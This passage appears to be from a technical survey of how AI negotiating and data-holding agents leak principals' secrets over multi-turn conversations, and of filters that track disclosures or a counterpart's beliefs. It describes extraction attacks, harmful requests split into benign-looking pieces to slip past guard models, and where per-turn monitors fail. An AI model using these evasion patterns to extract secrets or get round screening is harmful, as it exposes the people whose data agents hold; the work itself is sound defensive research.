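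Earlier turns can also make a model disclose more later. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026), models that kept the full history of a ten-turn conversation disclosed 3.6 to 4.8 times as much as models whose history the researchers cleared. The secrets were pieces of memorised training data, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a principal's private facts.

### Why the results differ

The six main studies differ in what they count as a leak, in what the other side does, and in which models they test.

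| Study | What counts as a leak | What the other side does | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | The delegate states the secret, or the counterpart guesses it with confidence | Adapts its questions to get one secret | Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 |
| Gurung and colleagues | An observer infers a private fact, at least in part | Reads the searches | Qwen3, GPT-OSS, Gemma4, three others |
| *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* | An agent states or paraphrases a protected value; separate tests for combinations | Follows a script | Qwen3-32B |
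| Sharma and colleagues | An agent states an inappropriate fact in full | Cooperates | Qwen3, Llama 3.1 |
| Juneja and colleagues | A judge can infer a private fact from the transcript, at least in part | Negotiates | GPT-5, GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two others |
| Maldonado Romero | The model repeats the secret, at least in part | Asks for it | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS, Qwen3-VL |

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study defines a leak. In the laptop example, none of the four replies states the seller's minimum, so Sharma and colleagues would have counted no leak. Juneja and colleagues' judge might have counted one, and Das and colleagues might have too if the buyer had made a confident guess. A researcher who looks only for stated values will record each secret as leaking at a single moment and miss what the counterpart had already inferred by then.

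A yes-or-no count can also miss partial progress. Das and colleagues tracked the probability the counterpart assigned to the patient's true condition. In conversations where it never guessed correctly, that probability mostly fell, but at some turns it was as much as 0.9 higher than at the start. A negotiating counterpart could act on a belief like that without being certain.

Leakage depends at least as much on whether the counterpart is trying to learn the secret. Sharma and colleagues put five different models in the counterpart's role without instructions to extract anything, and the average leakage rate stayed between 0.023 and 0.026. In CMPL, where extraction was the goal, changing the counterpart's model moved the success rate from 55% to 90%. Leakage may peak early in cooperative conversations because an agent explains its business at the beginning. A counterpart trying to extract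 a particular secret can keep going after the business is done, and in CMPL the adaptive counterparts mostly delayed the end of the task until they had extracted the secret.

Even the software around the model can change the result. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* compares eight frameworks for building agents, using the same model and scenarios. The leakage rate ranged from 0.29% with Google ADK to 43.38% with AutoGen. A difference of 20 or 30 percentage points between two studies may therefore have little to do with the models.

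Model age doesn't settle the dispute. CMPL's delegate dates from 2024, and a newer one might leak less. In Juneja and colleagues' negotiations, GPT-5 leaked less than half as much as GPT-4 under explicit instructions (25.0% against 56.0%). But Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in the same year as GPT-5, leaked almost as much as GPT-4. Newer models are also better at questioning, so progress may help the counterpart as much as the delegate. None of the six studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026.

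### How much a per-message check could catch

A per-message check can catch a secret at turn 2 or turn 40, as long as one reply contains it, so it could catch most of the leaks in these studies. In the 75% of CMPL conversations that leaked, the delegates stated the secret outright, even if it took many turns. Sharma and colleagues count only complete statements of a secret as leaks. In Maldonado Romero's dialogues, simple text matching found at least 97% of each model's leaks.

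A real filter will miss some disclosures. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* includes a filter that checks each message for protected values and removes or disguises those the recipient may not see. It reduced the disclosure rate from 96.7% to 29.25%, and in 95.5% of the remaining cases it had failed to detect the value. Negotiation secrets may be among the harder ones to detect. In the same study, Gemini-3.7-Flash passed on structured details such as account numbers and salaries at most 3.7% of the time, but confidential strategy 27.6% of the time and internal notes 36.4%. A seller's eagerness or deadline resembles strategy and notes more than structured details, and it has no fixed format for a pattern matcher to find.

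Leaks that need several messages make up the smaller part of the leaks researchers have measured. Gurung and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of their share. About a third of Qwen3-4B's leaks survived the filter that removed names found in the private documents, and about a ninth survived the stricter one. Some of the surviving leaks may still have come from single searches, and the filters may have prevented some combined leaks by removing the names that linked their parts. The partial leaks in *MAGPIE* could add to the total, since many hints may be too vague for a filter to block one at a time. Screening for harmful requests has the same problem. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) split harmful tasks into subtasks, and three guard models (models that screen text for harm) rated about 97% of the subtasks benign in isolation.

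So in most of the measured leaks, the model reveals the secret early or states it outright, and a developer who has no filter would gain most from a good per-message check. The estimate that the rest make up a ninth to a third of leaks comes from web searches. There is little reason to expect the same share in haggling, where every offer or refusal is a clue to the reservation price. None of these six studies tracks how a buyer's estimate of that price changes from one offer to the next.

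## Is it enough to show the filter the whole conversation?

A filter that misses leaks because it has no record of earlier replies can be given one. Some filters keep a list of the facts already sent, some reread the entire conversation, and some estimate what the counterpart now knows. In the most direct comparison of these approaches, giving an agent the history of past questions helped one model a great deal and made no clear difference to two others.

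Take the four replies about the laptop, which together revealed a minimum of $540. Each kind of memory would hold something different afterwards.

| What the filter remembers | What it holds after the four replies |
|---|---|
| A log of which item went to whom | "Minimum price" went to this buyer, four times |
| Accumulated personal data | Nothing about the minimum, because no reply contains a name, address or similar detail |
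| The full transcript | Four questions and four answers |
| A score of the conversation's course | A number, such as how far the talk has moved from its opening subject |
| An estimate of what the buyer knows | One possible price, $540 |

The transcript contains everything needed to find the $540, but the filter still has to work it out.

### Lists of what has been sent

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a program that sits between an agent and the outside services it uses. GAAP labels each private item, such as a passport number, and copies the label to anything the agent derives from that item. Before labelled data leaves, GAAP checks whether the user has allowed that item to go to that recipient, and asks the user if no answer is recorded. It then records the item, the recipient, the time and the contents of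 the call in a disclosure log.

The log helps GAAP recognise data that a recipient sends back. Suppose an agent gives an airline the user's passport number at check-in, and the user later asks it to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. GAAP finds in the log that the airline has the passport number, labels the confirmation as possibly containing it, and checks whether the friend is allowed to have it. Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and GAAP blocked every attempt to extract data. With GAAP, agents completed up to 10% fewer tasks and took nearly seven times as long.

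But each permission covers one item and one recipient. If a seller has separately agreed to share her first name, employer and neighbourhood with a buyer, GAAP will send all three, even if together they identify her. The log contains the information needed to notice this, but no rule uses it that way.

Labels catch some leaks that the wording doesn't show. In the brother and sister case, the delegate had to use the seller's deadline to state that the two deadlines differ, so GAAP would label the statement and ask before sending it.

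The same caution makes GAAP a poor fit for a reservation price. Once GAAP has let the delegate's language model read the minimum, it labels every later message the model plans for that task, even a greeting. If the seller allowed the buyer to have the minimum, all four laptop replies would pass, and if she forbade it, the delegate could not reply at all. She could also approve each message "just once", but then she would have to track the total leakage herself.

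Panjwani's CAMP, which protects the personal details that people give to chatbots, does consider combinations of details. According to Panjwani's software page, CAMP detects personal data after each turn and updates a graph that links the types of data, such as name and employer, that have appeared together. It then computes an exposure score and, if the score crosses a threshold, replaces the real details with pseudonyms throughout the history. CAMP protected the user's identity in four synthetic conversations where masking each message separately had failed, but four synthetic conversations are closer to a demonstration than a test.

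Rewriting the conversation history can help when a program resends the whole conversation to a model provider on every turn, but it wouldn't help a delegate, because the buyer has already read the earlier messages. A delegate's filter has to act before it releases a reply that would reveal the secret when combined with those messages.

### Six defences against a questioner with a plan

The main evidence on what memory adds comes from Patil and colleagues, who tested agents given progressively more information about the questioner. They built 119 scenarios like the one about John's heart, in which a sensitive fact can be inferred only by combining several agents' tables.

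In one scenario, an attacker called Alice wants to know who flew to Honolulu at the company's expense. Her own notes match employee numbers to flights. One agent has records of how employees paid for their trips, another has their names and departments, and a third has the approvals. By asking each agent in turn, Alice learns that Jane Smith in Marketing flew on a company voucher and that Manager B approved it. Patil and colleagues paired sensitive inferences like this with harmless ones that also require several tables, so an agent that refuses everything scores badly.

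The researchers gave the attacker, Alice, a correct plan that specified whom to ask for what, and in what order. A language model, Qwen3-32B, turned the plan into questions and asked them one at a time.

They tested six defences on three models. Each cell below gives the percentage of attacks that failed, then the percentage of harmless inquiries that succeeded.

| Defence | What the agent uses | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
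|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | Its own table | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Sensitive list | The table and a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Query history | The table, the list and past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | All of these and an estimate of what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
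| Self-voting | The same as query history, but the agent votes several times and one vote to block is enough | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Shared histories | Every agent's past questions and answers; all agents vote and one vote to block is enough | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

Patil and colleagues define the blocking rate as the percentage of attacks that fail, including those that fail because the attacker made a mistake. With plain reasoning, 31.1% of both the attacks on Qwen3-32B and the harmless inquiries failed. Gemini's two failure rates also match, at 34.1%. These agents were probably not protecting anything, and the questioner just failed about a third of the time.

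Adding past questions to the list of sensitive combinations lowered Qwen3-32B's blocking rate from 35.8% to 29.8% but raised GPT-5's from 75.9% to 92.1%. With at most 119 scenarios of each kind, Qwen3-32B's fall of six percentage points and Gemini's rise of about five could easily be chance, but GPT-5's gain is too large to dismiss as chance.

The wording of the prompts may explain why the history helped so little with the other two models. The prompt Patil and colleagues print for the query-history defence instructs the agent to decide whether it can answer from its own table and, if not, which other agent to ask. It doesn't instruct the agent to consider whether the questions together could reveal a secret, though GPT-5 apparently did so anyway.

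The theory-of-mind prompt instructs the agent to compare the entire sequence of questions with a known sensitive combination, and to report adversarial intent if the questioner seems to be collecting all or most of the parts, but not if they are getting only some. With this prompt, the blocking rate rose to between 89% and 97%. The agent judges what the questioner knows in words rather than calculating a probability, and its judgement relies on someone having listed the sensitive combination beforehand.

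Self-voting also suggests that Qwen3-32B already had enough information. It uses the same information as the query-history defence but blocked 97.1% of attacks instead of 29.8%. Letting a single vote decide makes any refusal more likely, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the success rate of harmless inquiries fell by only seven points.

Compared with plain reasoning, estimating the questioner's aims lowered the success rate of harmless inquiries from 68.9% to 57.1% with Qwen3-32B and from 65.9% to 52.9% with Gemini. With GPT-5, the rate fell only from 63.6% to 61.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

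Sharing histories recovered most of this loss. Each agent sees what the attacker asked the others and what they replied, then votes to answer, block or give a vague reply. This defence blocked 86% to 90% of attacks, and 66% to 70% of harmless inquiries succeeded, about as many as with plain reasoning. In the Honolulu scenario, the theory-of-mind defence blocked all three of Alice's questions to other agents. With shared histories, the agents told her how the employees had paid, which is harmless by itself, and then withheld the names and approvals.

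A single agent that conducts a whole negotiation already has all the questions and answers. Sharing them matters more when several agents act for one principal, for example when a buyer can write separately to the agents handling sales and delivery.

Even the best of these defences often allowed a sensitive inference or blocked a harmless one. Patil and colleagues also counted how often a defence handled both inferences in a pair correctly. The highest rate was 61.8%, for Gemini with shared histories.

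Giving the attacker a plan could bias the results in either direction. An attacker that had to work out which facts to combine might do worse. But the plan doesn't account for the defence, and a better attacker might disguise its questions after a refusal. The models date from 2025, and those available in late 2026 may need less prompting to notice a pattern. The scenarios also test whether agents can stop someone from joining data tables, which is a different problem from haggling. A developer can list "name, payment method and approval" as a combination to protect, but there is no comparable list of the questions that would reveal a price.

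### Scoring the course of a conversation

A filter can also condense the conversation into a running score. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* does this for what it calls Conversational Risk Accumulation. A conversation meets its definition if it breaks a policy as a whole, no single exchange scores above a per-turn filter's threshold, and some score that uses the history would cross its own threshold. If a better per-turn filter caught one of the exchanges, the same conversation would therefore no longer meet the definition, though it would still break the policy.

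The framework computes three signals:

- **Drift** measures how far the conversation has moved from its stated purpose. A small model turns the purpose and a summary of the conversation into lists of numbers, and the signal is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists.
- **Accumulation** tracks what the model has disclosed about each person, organisation or place. More sensitive details carry more weight, and the score rises faster as a profile nears completion. If a person has six details of equal sensitivity, disclosing one gives a score of about 0.005, disclosing three gives 0.125, and disclosing all six gives 1.
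- **The compliance gradient** is positive when the model's refusals become rarer over recent turns, which may mean that a user is wearing it down.

A fair test of such scores has to control for conversation length. In an older collection, every gradual attack had three user turns and every other conversation had one, so a program that counted turns could separate them perfectly. *Stateful Guardrails* introduces a benchmark of 1,200 synthetic conversations, each with eight user turns. Half are risky, and half are harmless "twins" on the same topics.

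The results use AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen risky conversation above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank harmless conversations higher.

A fixed weighted sum of the three signals scored only 0.598. A small neural network trained on the signals and a few other features scored 0.993. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the templates behind the conversations, the retrained network's score fell to 0.829, so it had evidently learned some of the original wording. A variant trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 on both the original and paraphrased versions. Neither network reliably handled types of attack missing from its training data, and both often ranked those conversations backwards.

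The weighted sum did worst on conversations in which a user gradually collects facts about someone, with an AUROC of 0.159. *Stateful Guardrails* attributes this to the accumulation signal. The harmless conversations paired with them discuss historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and mention many names and places that the software counts as disclosures. The risky conversations concern fictional people and contain fewer such mentions, so the signal can be higher for the harmless ones.

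The framework's own tests suggest that drift contributed more to the poor result. Removing drift raised the AUROC for these conversations to 0.678, while removing the accumulation signal lowered it to 0. But a filter that counts names and places still can't distinguish a biography of Curie from a file on a private individual unless it is told whose facts are confidential.

The researchers also tested human-written conversations, using 750 gradual attacks and 222 ordinary chats, all with three user turns. Llama Guard 3, a screening model that reads the whole transcript, scored 0.695 on these conversations, down from 0.996 on the synthetic benchmark. Another screening model, Qwen3Guard, scored 0.997. Access to the full transcript was therefore enough for only one of the two models. The small network, trained only on synthetic conversations, scored 0.919, but it caught only 20.7% of the attacks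 at the threshold chosen on synthetic data.

The attacks and the ordinary chats come from different collections, so a model might partly be telling the collections apart rather than detecting attacks. The attacks are also attempts to get harmful content, not a principal's secrets.

On the synthetic benchmark, GPT-4o mini ranked every conversation correctly after reading the full transcript. *Stateful Guardrails* calls this method too slow and costly for wide use, at one to three seconds and about $0.0003 per conversation. That delay and cost would matter little to someone selling a laptop, even if the filter reread the conversation before every reply.

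None of the three signals seems likely to catch the laptop leak. The buyer stays on the subject of price, the answers contain no names or places, and the delegate's "no" is a bargaining position, not a refusal to talk.

### Reading the model's internal state

NeuroFilter, by Das and Fioretto, analyzes a language model's activations instead of the transcript's text. An activation is the long list of numbers that a layer of the model produces as it processes a conversation. After each turn, NeuroFilter takes the activation from one layer and measures how far it has moved in a direction associated with attempts to get forbidden information. A simple classifier learns this direction from examples of harmless and malicious conversations.

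If *a*ₜ is the activation after turn *t* and *w* is the learned direction, the score adds up the movement at each turn:

*C*ₜ = (*a*₁ − *a*₀)·*w* + (*a*₂ − *a*₁)·*w* + … + (*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁)·*w* = (*a*ₜ − *a*₀)·*w*

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. All the intermediate terms cancel, so the score depends only on where the conversation began and where it is now. The filter needs very little memory of its own because the model has already processed the history, which *a*ₜ reflects.

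Das and Fioretto tested NeuroFilter on the insurance scenario from the earlier CMPL audit, where a caller tries to learn a patient's confidential details. They used 80 conversations of 20 turns each and reserved half for testing. NeuroFilter detected every attack within three turns on three models. It wrongly flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations, at turn 2 on one model. Llama Guard 4, with the privacy rule in its instructions, let 65% of the attacks through and flagged every harmless conversation. NeuroFilter added about 0.06 milliseconds per turn, compared with 379 for Llama Guard.

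A harder test used harmful requests that an attacker had split into innocent-looking pieces. Across 900 conversations, half of them attacks, NeuroFilter's accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%. The harmful requests ranged from criminal advice to hate speech, and Das and Fioretto suggest that a separate classifier for each type might do better.

NeuroFilter needs access to the model's activations, which a developer who rents a closed model usually doesn't have. It also has to be trained for each privacy rule. The directions it learned for the insurance scenario and for a scheduling scenario were almost unrelated, and a general harmfulness classifier never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance questions. Das and Fioretto recommend retraining NeuroFilter whenever the underlying model changes.

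The larger problem for a negotiation is that NeuroFilter detects the other side's intent, not what it has learned. An insurer who asks about family history is going beyond the legitimate purpose of the call, but a buyer who asks whether $520 would be enough for a laptop could be probing for the lowest price the seller will accept or, just as easily, trying to buy it.

### What the filter has to do with its memory

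Seeing the whole conversation helps only if the filter looks for the right thing in it. For secrets made of separate facts, the experiments suggest that a workable design would record what each counterpart has received, list the combinations of facts that would reveal a secret, and check before every reply whether it would complete one. Patil and colleagues' agents did much better when instructed to make that check.

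The record should include the delegate's answers as well as the questions, because a "yes" and a "no" rule out different prices. The theory-of-mind prompt lists only the questions, which is enough to spot someone collecting tables but not to track what they have learned about a price.

When the secret is a price, the filter must also infer from "yes, below $560" and "no, not below $540" that only one candidate price is left. A capable model might do this from the transcript, but none of these experiments tested it. Keeping a short list of the prices still possible would make the inference explicit, and the filter could then discard the transcript.

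A disclosure tracker should also keep one record per counterpart rather than one per conversation, because a buyer who comes back the next day remembers the earlier answers. CAMP and *Stateful Guardrails* score one conversation at a time, whereas GAAP's log persists from one task to the next.

Even a complete record of the conversation leaves out what the counterpart has learned elsewhere. If a neighbour has told the laptop's buyer that the seller would go below $560, the last three replies are enough to reveal the minimum, but a filter that has only the conversation will still count nine possible prices.

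## How can a filter calculate what the counterpart could already infer?

A filter can keep its own estimate of the counterpart's beliefs and update it after every reply. Before releasing an answer, it calculates what the counterpart would believe after seeing it, and blocks the answer if that belief would be too close to the secret. With a short list of possible secrets and yes-or-no answers, this calculation is exact and takes almost no time. In an open conversation, most of its inputs are estimates, and a bad estimate can let the secret out unnoticed.

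### Belief tracking on sixteen prices

The developer supplies a list of possible secrets, a prior probability for each, and a threshold that no probability may exceed. For each question, the filter then takes five steps:

1. It lists every reply that could be true, given the secrets that are still possible.
2. For each of those replies, it computes the posterior, which is what the counterpart would believe after hearing it.
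3. It compares the highest probability in each posterior with the threshold.
4. If any posterior exceeds the threshold, it blocks the answer. Otherwise it releases the true one.
5. After a release, it stores the matching posterior as the prior for the next question. After a block, it keeps the old prior.

The comparison includes replies the delegate won't give, because otherwise the block itself could reveal the answer.

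The posterior comes from Bayes' rule:

new probability of a secret = old probability × chance of this reply if that secret is true ÷ overall chance of this reply

The likelihood of a reply is the chance that the delegate would give it if a particular secret were true. When the delegate always answers truthfully, the likelihood is 1 for every secret that fits the reply and 0 for the rest. The update then removes the secrets that don't fit and scales up the probabilities of the others until they add to 1.

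In the laptop example, the true minimum of $540 is one of 16 equally likely prices, and the rule is that no price's probability may exceed 1/4.

| Would the seller take something... | Prices left if yes | Prices left if no | Highest probability | Decision | Belief stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| under $560? | 8 | 8 | 1/8 | Release "yes" | $400 to $540, 1/8 each |
| under $480? | 4 | 4 | 1/4 | Release "no" | $480 to $540, 1/4 each |
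| under $520? | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | Block | Unchanged |
| under $540? | 3 | 1 | 1 | Block | Unchanged |

From then on, the filter blocks every question whose answer would rule out any of the four remaining prices. It can still answer questions whose answers the buyer already knows, such as whether the seller would take less than $460. The buyer's chance of guessing the exact minimum stays at one in four, no matter how many more questions they ask.

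A rule about the exact figure still lets the buyer get close to it. The four remaining prices are adjacent, so the buyer can offer $540, knowing the seller would accept, and overpay by at most $60. To prevent this, a seller could instead limit the buyer's confidence in a statement, for example by capping the buyer's probability for "the minimum is below $560" at 0.9. That probability starts at 1/2, and a "yes" to the opening question would raise it to 1, so the filter would block that answer too.

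### When the prior is wrong

Suppose the buyer knows that minimums for such laptops always come from the series $420, $460, $500 and so on, up to $700. Only eight of the 16 prices are in that series. The "yes" to "under $560?" leaves this buyer with $420, $460, $500 and $540, at 1/4 each. The "no" to "under $480?" then leaves only $500 and $540, at 1/2 each, which breaks the rule.

The filter's record still lists four prices, each with a probability of 1/4. If the filter had started with the buyer's prior, it would have blocked the answer about $480. But nothing in the conversation shows that the filter's own prior was wrong, because the buyer asked the same questions and got the same answers as anyone else.

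The list also has to contain the true secret. If the seller would take no less than $720, a truthful "no" to an offer of $710 rules out all 16 prices on the list. The filter's prior gave that reply zero probability, so Bayes' rule divides by zero and gives no new belief.

### Knowledge-based policies

The algorithm is older than language-model agents. Mardziel, Magill and colleagues proposed it in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-Based Security Policies* (2011) for a program that answers advertisers' questions about a person's data, and gave a fuller account in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2013). They took the method of revising beliefs from earlier work by Michael Clarkson and colleagues, and added the threshold check and a faster way to compute it. Under a knowledge-based policy, the owner limits how well each questioner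 may be able to guess each fact, instead of marking it public or private.

In the main example, Bob was born on 27 September and wants no advertiser to have better than a 20% chance of guessing the day. On 17 September, an advertiser asks whether his birthday falls within the next seven days. The program answers "no", which leaves 358 of the 365 days. The next day the advertiser asks again. Another "no" would leave 357 days, but a "yes" would leave only the day that has just entered the seven-day window. The program therefore refuses to answer, even though the true answer is a harmless "no".

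The threshold applies to the worst possible answer rather than the average. Averaged over both answers to the advertiser's original question, the chance of guessing Bob's birthday afterwards is about 0.5%. But a "yes" would have narrowed it to seven days, making the chance one in seven. The average understates that risk, just as the average leakage over all laptop sellers understated the full disclosure of the $540 minimum.

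Tracking the actual answers also lets the program answer more questions. Suppose the advertiser's second question came five days after the first, so the two windows overlapped by two days. A program that had to approve both questions in advance would refuse, because two yeses would narrow the birthday to those two days. Once the first answer is "no", that outcome is impossible. A "yes" to the second question would then leave five possible days, each with the maximum permitted probability of 20%, so the program can answer.

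*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Calderón Trilla, Hicks and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the questioner's chance of guessing the secret in one try starts within the limit, it never rises above it. The theorem assumes that the filter's model covers the questioner's true prior, that this prior gives the true secret some probability, and that the questioner learns about the secret only from the filter. The buyer who knows the $40 pattern breaks the first assumption, unless the filter's model allows for such a buyer. A buyer who talks to the seller's neighbour between offers breaks the last.

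Mardziel and colleagues suggest tracking several possible beliefs for each questioner and answering only if all of them stay within the limit. For the laptop, the filter could track one imagined buyer who considers all 16 prices possible and another who considers only the eight in the series. It would then block the answer about $480 for everyone. A buyer with no inside knowledge would lose that answer too, and allowing for more kinds of buyer can only reduce what the delegate may say. If one of the imagined buyers already knows enough to exceed the limit, blocking answers cannot bring that buyer back within it.

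Differential privacy avoids the need for a prior by adding enough random noise that one person's data barely changes the answer. It suits statistics about many people better than questions about one. Mardziel and colleagues calculate that, at a commonly recommended setting, the answer about Bob's birthday would be right only about 52% of the time. An exact answer is much more useful to an honest questioner, so choosing a prior can be worth the trouble.

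### A secret that leaks through other people's facts

*Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2017) applied the same approach to databases. Its system, Angerona, lets an administrator limit how confident each user can become in each protected statement. A hospital could, for instance, require that one researcher stay less than 50% confident that a patient has lung cancer, and set a different limit for another researcher.

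Angerona's model also describes how facts depend on one another. In Guarnieri and colleagues' example, every patient has a 5% chance of cancer. Smoking adds 25 percentage points, and each parent with cancer adds 15. Carl, a patient, and his father both smoke. Knowing only this, a researcher would put Carl's chance at about 35%. Learning that his mother has cancer raises it to 49.5%, just inside the limit, and then learning that his father has it too raises it to 60%. A filter would therefore have to refuse the question about his father, even if Carl's diagnosis is the only secret it protects.

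Secrets in a negotiation depend on one another in the same way. A seller who has lost her job is more likely to be in a hurry and to accept a low price, so a remark about her job should change the filter's probabilities for her deadline and her minimum price. A filter with a separate table for each secret would miss these connections. Asif and Amiri also assume independence, so their limit on the leakage from a chain of agents holds only if the agents' secrets are unrelated.

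### Why the exact calculation gets slow

A filter can easily list 16 possible prices, but if secrets are related, it has to list every combination of them. If the seller also has one of 14 possible deadlines, may or may not have another buyer, and may or may not need the money, there are 896 combinations. Twenty more yes-or-no facts bring the total to about 940 million, and the filter would have to update each one for every possible reply.

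Mardziel and colleagues reduce the work by grouping combinations. They describe a belief with a few boxes, such as all birthdays in the first 260 days of the year combined with all birth years from 1956 to 1992. For each box, the program stores bounds on how many possibilities it contains and how probable they are. The running time then depends mainly on how complicated the question is. A program that checked possibilities one by one needed about 17 seconds for the birthday question with 37 possible birth years, and with 101 years it made little progress in a minute. The program using boxes gave the exact answer in about 0.008 seconds in both cases. It took tens to hundreds of milliseconds across all the test questions except those about distance.

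Boxes fail when a question links two secrets. Mardziel and colleagues tested a query about whether a person is within a certain distance of a place, which links latitude to longitude. The box version could not represent this link, so it defaulted to the safest assumption, that the questioner might know everything, and would have refused to answer. More flexible shapes handled the query exactly, but they took from a few seconds to a few minutes on the other test questions. A buyer who asks for a lower price in return for earlier collection similarly links the seller's minimum price to the deadline.

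Imprecise boxes overstate what the questioner knows, so the filter may refuse a harmless answer, but it won't release one that breaks the limit. Calderón Trilla and colleagues warn that estimating probabilities from random samples, the usual shortcut in statistics, can instead understate the questioner's knowledge. *Anosy* (2022) extended the cautious approach with box-like approximations whose correctness a computer can check.

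Guarnieri and colleagues made the problem easier by restricting which dependencies the model may contain. The general problem is #P-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Angerona's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the database if the dependencies form no loops, even ignoring their direction, and if every question and every secret concerns a single fact. On a desktop computer, with up to 100,000 patients and 100 secrets, each check took less than 0.3 seconds. The one-time setup of the model took up to two and a half minutes.

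The ban on loops excludes some ordinary situations. For example, losing her job might make a seller impatient and also lower her minimum, and impatience might lower the minimum further. These three facts form a loop. The loop is harmless if the filter can list all the combinations, as it can for one seller and a few facts, but it would be a problem for a company whose delegate draws on thousands of linked records. Angerona can still protect such data, but its speed is no longer guaranteed.

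Some recent systems keep the list short by design. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, trained 128 versions of a small language model on overlapping parts of a private text collection. The secret is which version is the real one. With each token (a word or part of a word) it prints, the system updates the probability of each version, and it adds noise where the likely versions would choose different tokens. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) describes a database that updates its estimate of the questioner's belief after every noisy answer. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) explains that such tracking is needed because adding up limits on single answers can give the wrong total when the secret stays the same and the questioner adapts.

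### What an open conversation demands

The likelihoods are much harder to obtain in free conversation. With yes-or-no answers, they are 1 or 0, but a delegate that writes its own sentences can express the same refusal in many ways, and its wording may depend on the secret. Suppose the minimum could still be $480, $500, $520 or $540, each equally likely, and the delegate replies to a $500 offer that this is "a bit tight". If it would write this 60% of the time when the minimum is one of the two higher prices, but only 20% of the time when it is one of the two lower ones, the reply raises the probability of each higher price from 1/4 to 3/8. This breaks the rule even though the message states no figure and rules out no price.

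*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) models an agent's message as a random choice whose probabilities depend on its private information. For a language model, those probabilities also depend on the prompt, how the software samples words, and any step that selects among drafts. A filter with access to the delegate's model could estimate them by putting each of the 16 possible minimums into the briefing and calculating the draft's probability each time. This takes 16 calculations per draft, and the provider of a closed model may not reveal the probabilities.

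*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, shows how much information an exact answer needs. It computes what an ideal observer would infer about a counterpart's reservation price and urgency from its opening offer, counter-offers, acceptances, decisions to walk away and tone. This is possible only because the counterpart is a simulation, so the benchmark's designers know the probability of every move.

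The arithmetic is no longer a serious obstacle. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested how seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters revised their beliefs over many turns, and found that the revisions matched Bayes' rule only occasionally. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) found that modern reasoning models compute posteriors exactly when a formula exists and stay consistent over more than ten observations. When the models could also run code, they came close even without a formula. In these tests, though, Filbry and colleagues chose the prior and, in the environment with exact answers, designed the process that produced the evidence, whereas a negotiating agent has to work out both for itself.

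For some secrets, the filter must extract facts from messages before it can calculate anything. If the secret is the seller's identity, the filter must detect that one message mentions a nurse and another mentions Austin, then work out how many people fit both. According to *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026), this is difficult because people disclose such details in no fixed form and the details are statistically related.

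Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) built a method for this calculation, called BRANCH, in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*. A language model orders the disclosed details and identifies which depend on which. It turns each detail into a statistical question, such as what percentage of a town's technology workers are mothers, and answers from what it learned in training. A short program then multiplies the answers by the population to estimate how many people match.

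BRANCH's estimate was within a factor of five of the reference figure for about 73% of the test documents. Ordinary step-by-step prompting did worse, partly because it treated related details as independent. When a post mentioned both autism and social anxiety, for example, the model multiplied the two rates as if one condition didn't make the other more likely. The 73% may overstate how well BRANCH would work inside a filter, because Zheng and colleagues gave the models a correct list of the details in each post, whereas a filter would have to find those details itself.

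An error of a factor of five also matters much more for a price than for an identity. Picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33 bits, and a factor of five is 2.3 bits. Picking out the laptop's minimum price takes only 4 bits, so with the same error the filter could count 15 possible prices when the buyer has narrowed them to three.

The developer must also decide in advance what counts as a secret. A tracker that covers only prices will let through the news that the seller is moving out on the 30th, unless someone has marked the deadline as secret. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani found a case of this in their own model. At one setting, an observer could learn practically nothing about which records had trained the real version of the model, yet it still printed a string that they had planted in the data, because their guarantee covered the choice of version and not the text.

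The prior is harder still, because it has to include what the counterpart knows from elsewhere. Mardziel and colleagues could use published statistics about the ages of Facebook's users for birthdays. A laptop seller's delegate might start from recent sale prices, but those don't show the least that sellers would have accepted. According to Guarnieri and colleagues, finding out exactly what attackers know is an open problem.

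Buyers can also get outside knowledge from each other. Mardziel and colleagues suggest tracking what each questioner could believe alone and what they could believe if they all shared their answers, and refusing to answer if either exceeds the limit. After four buyers have each asked the laptop seller's delegate a question, the delegate may be unable to tell a fifth anything more about the price.

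### A learned estimate in place of the calculation

Chauhan and Revankar replace the exact calculation with a neural network that estimates the leakage of each turn. Their monitor, NIMBUS, guards passwords and access keys. The network receives the reply, the conversation so far and a candidate secret, and scores how well they fit together. It does this for the true secret and for 16 decoys. NIMBUS converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and computes

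leakage in bits = log₂(17 × share of the true secret)

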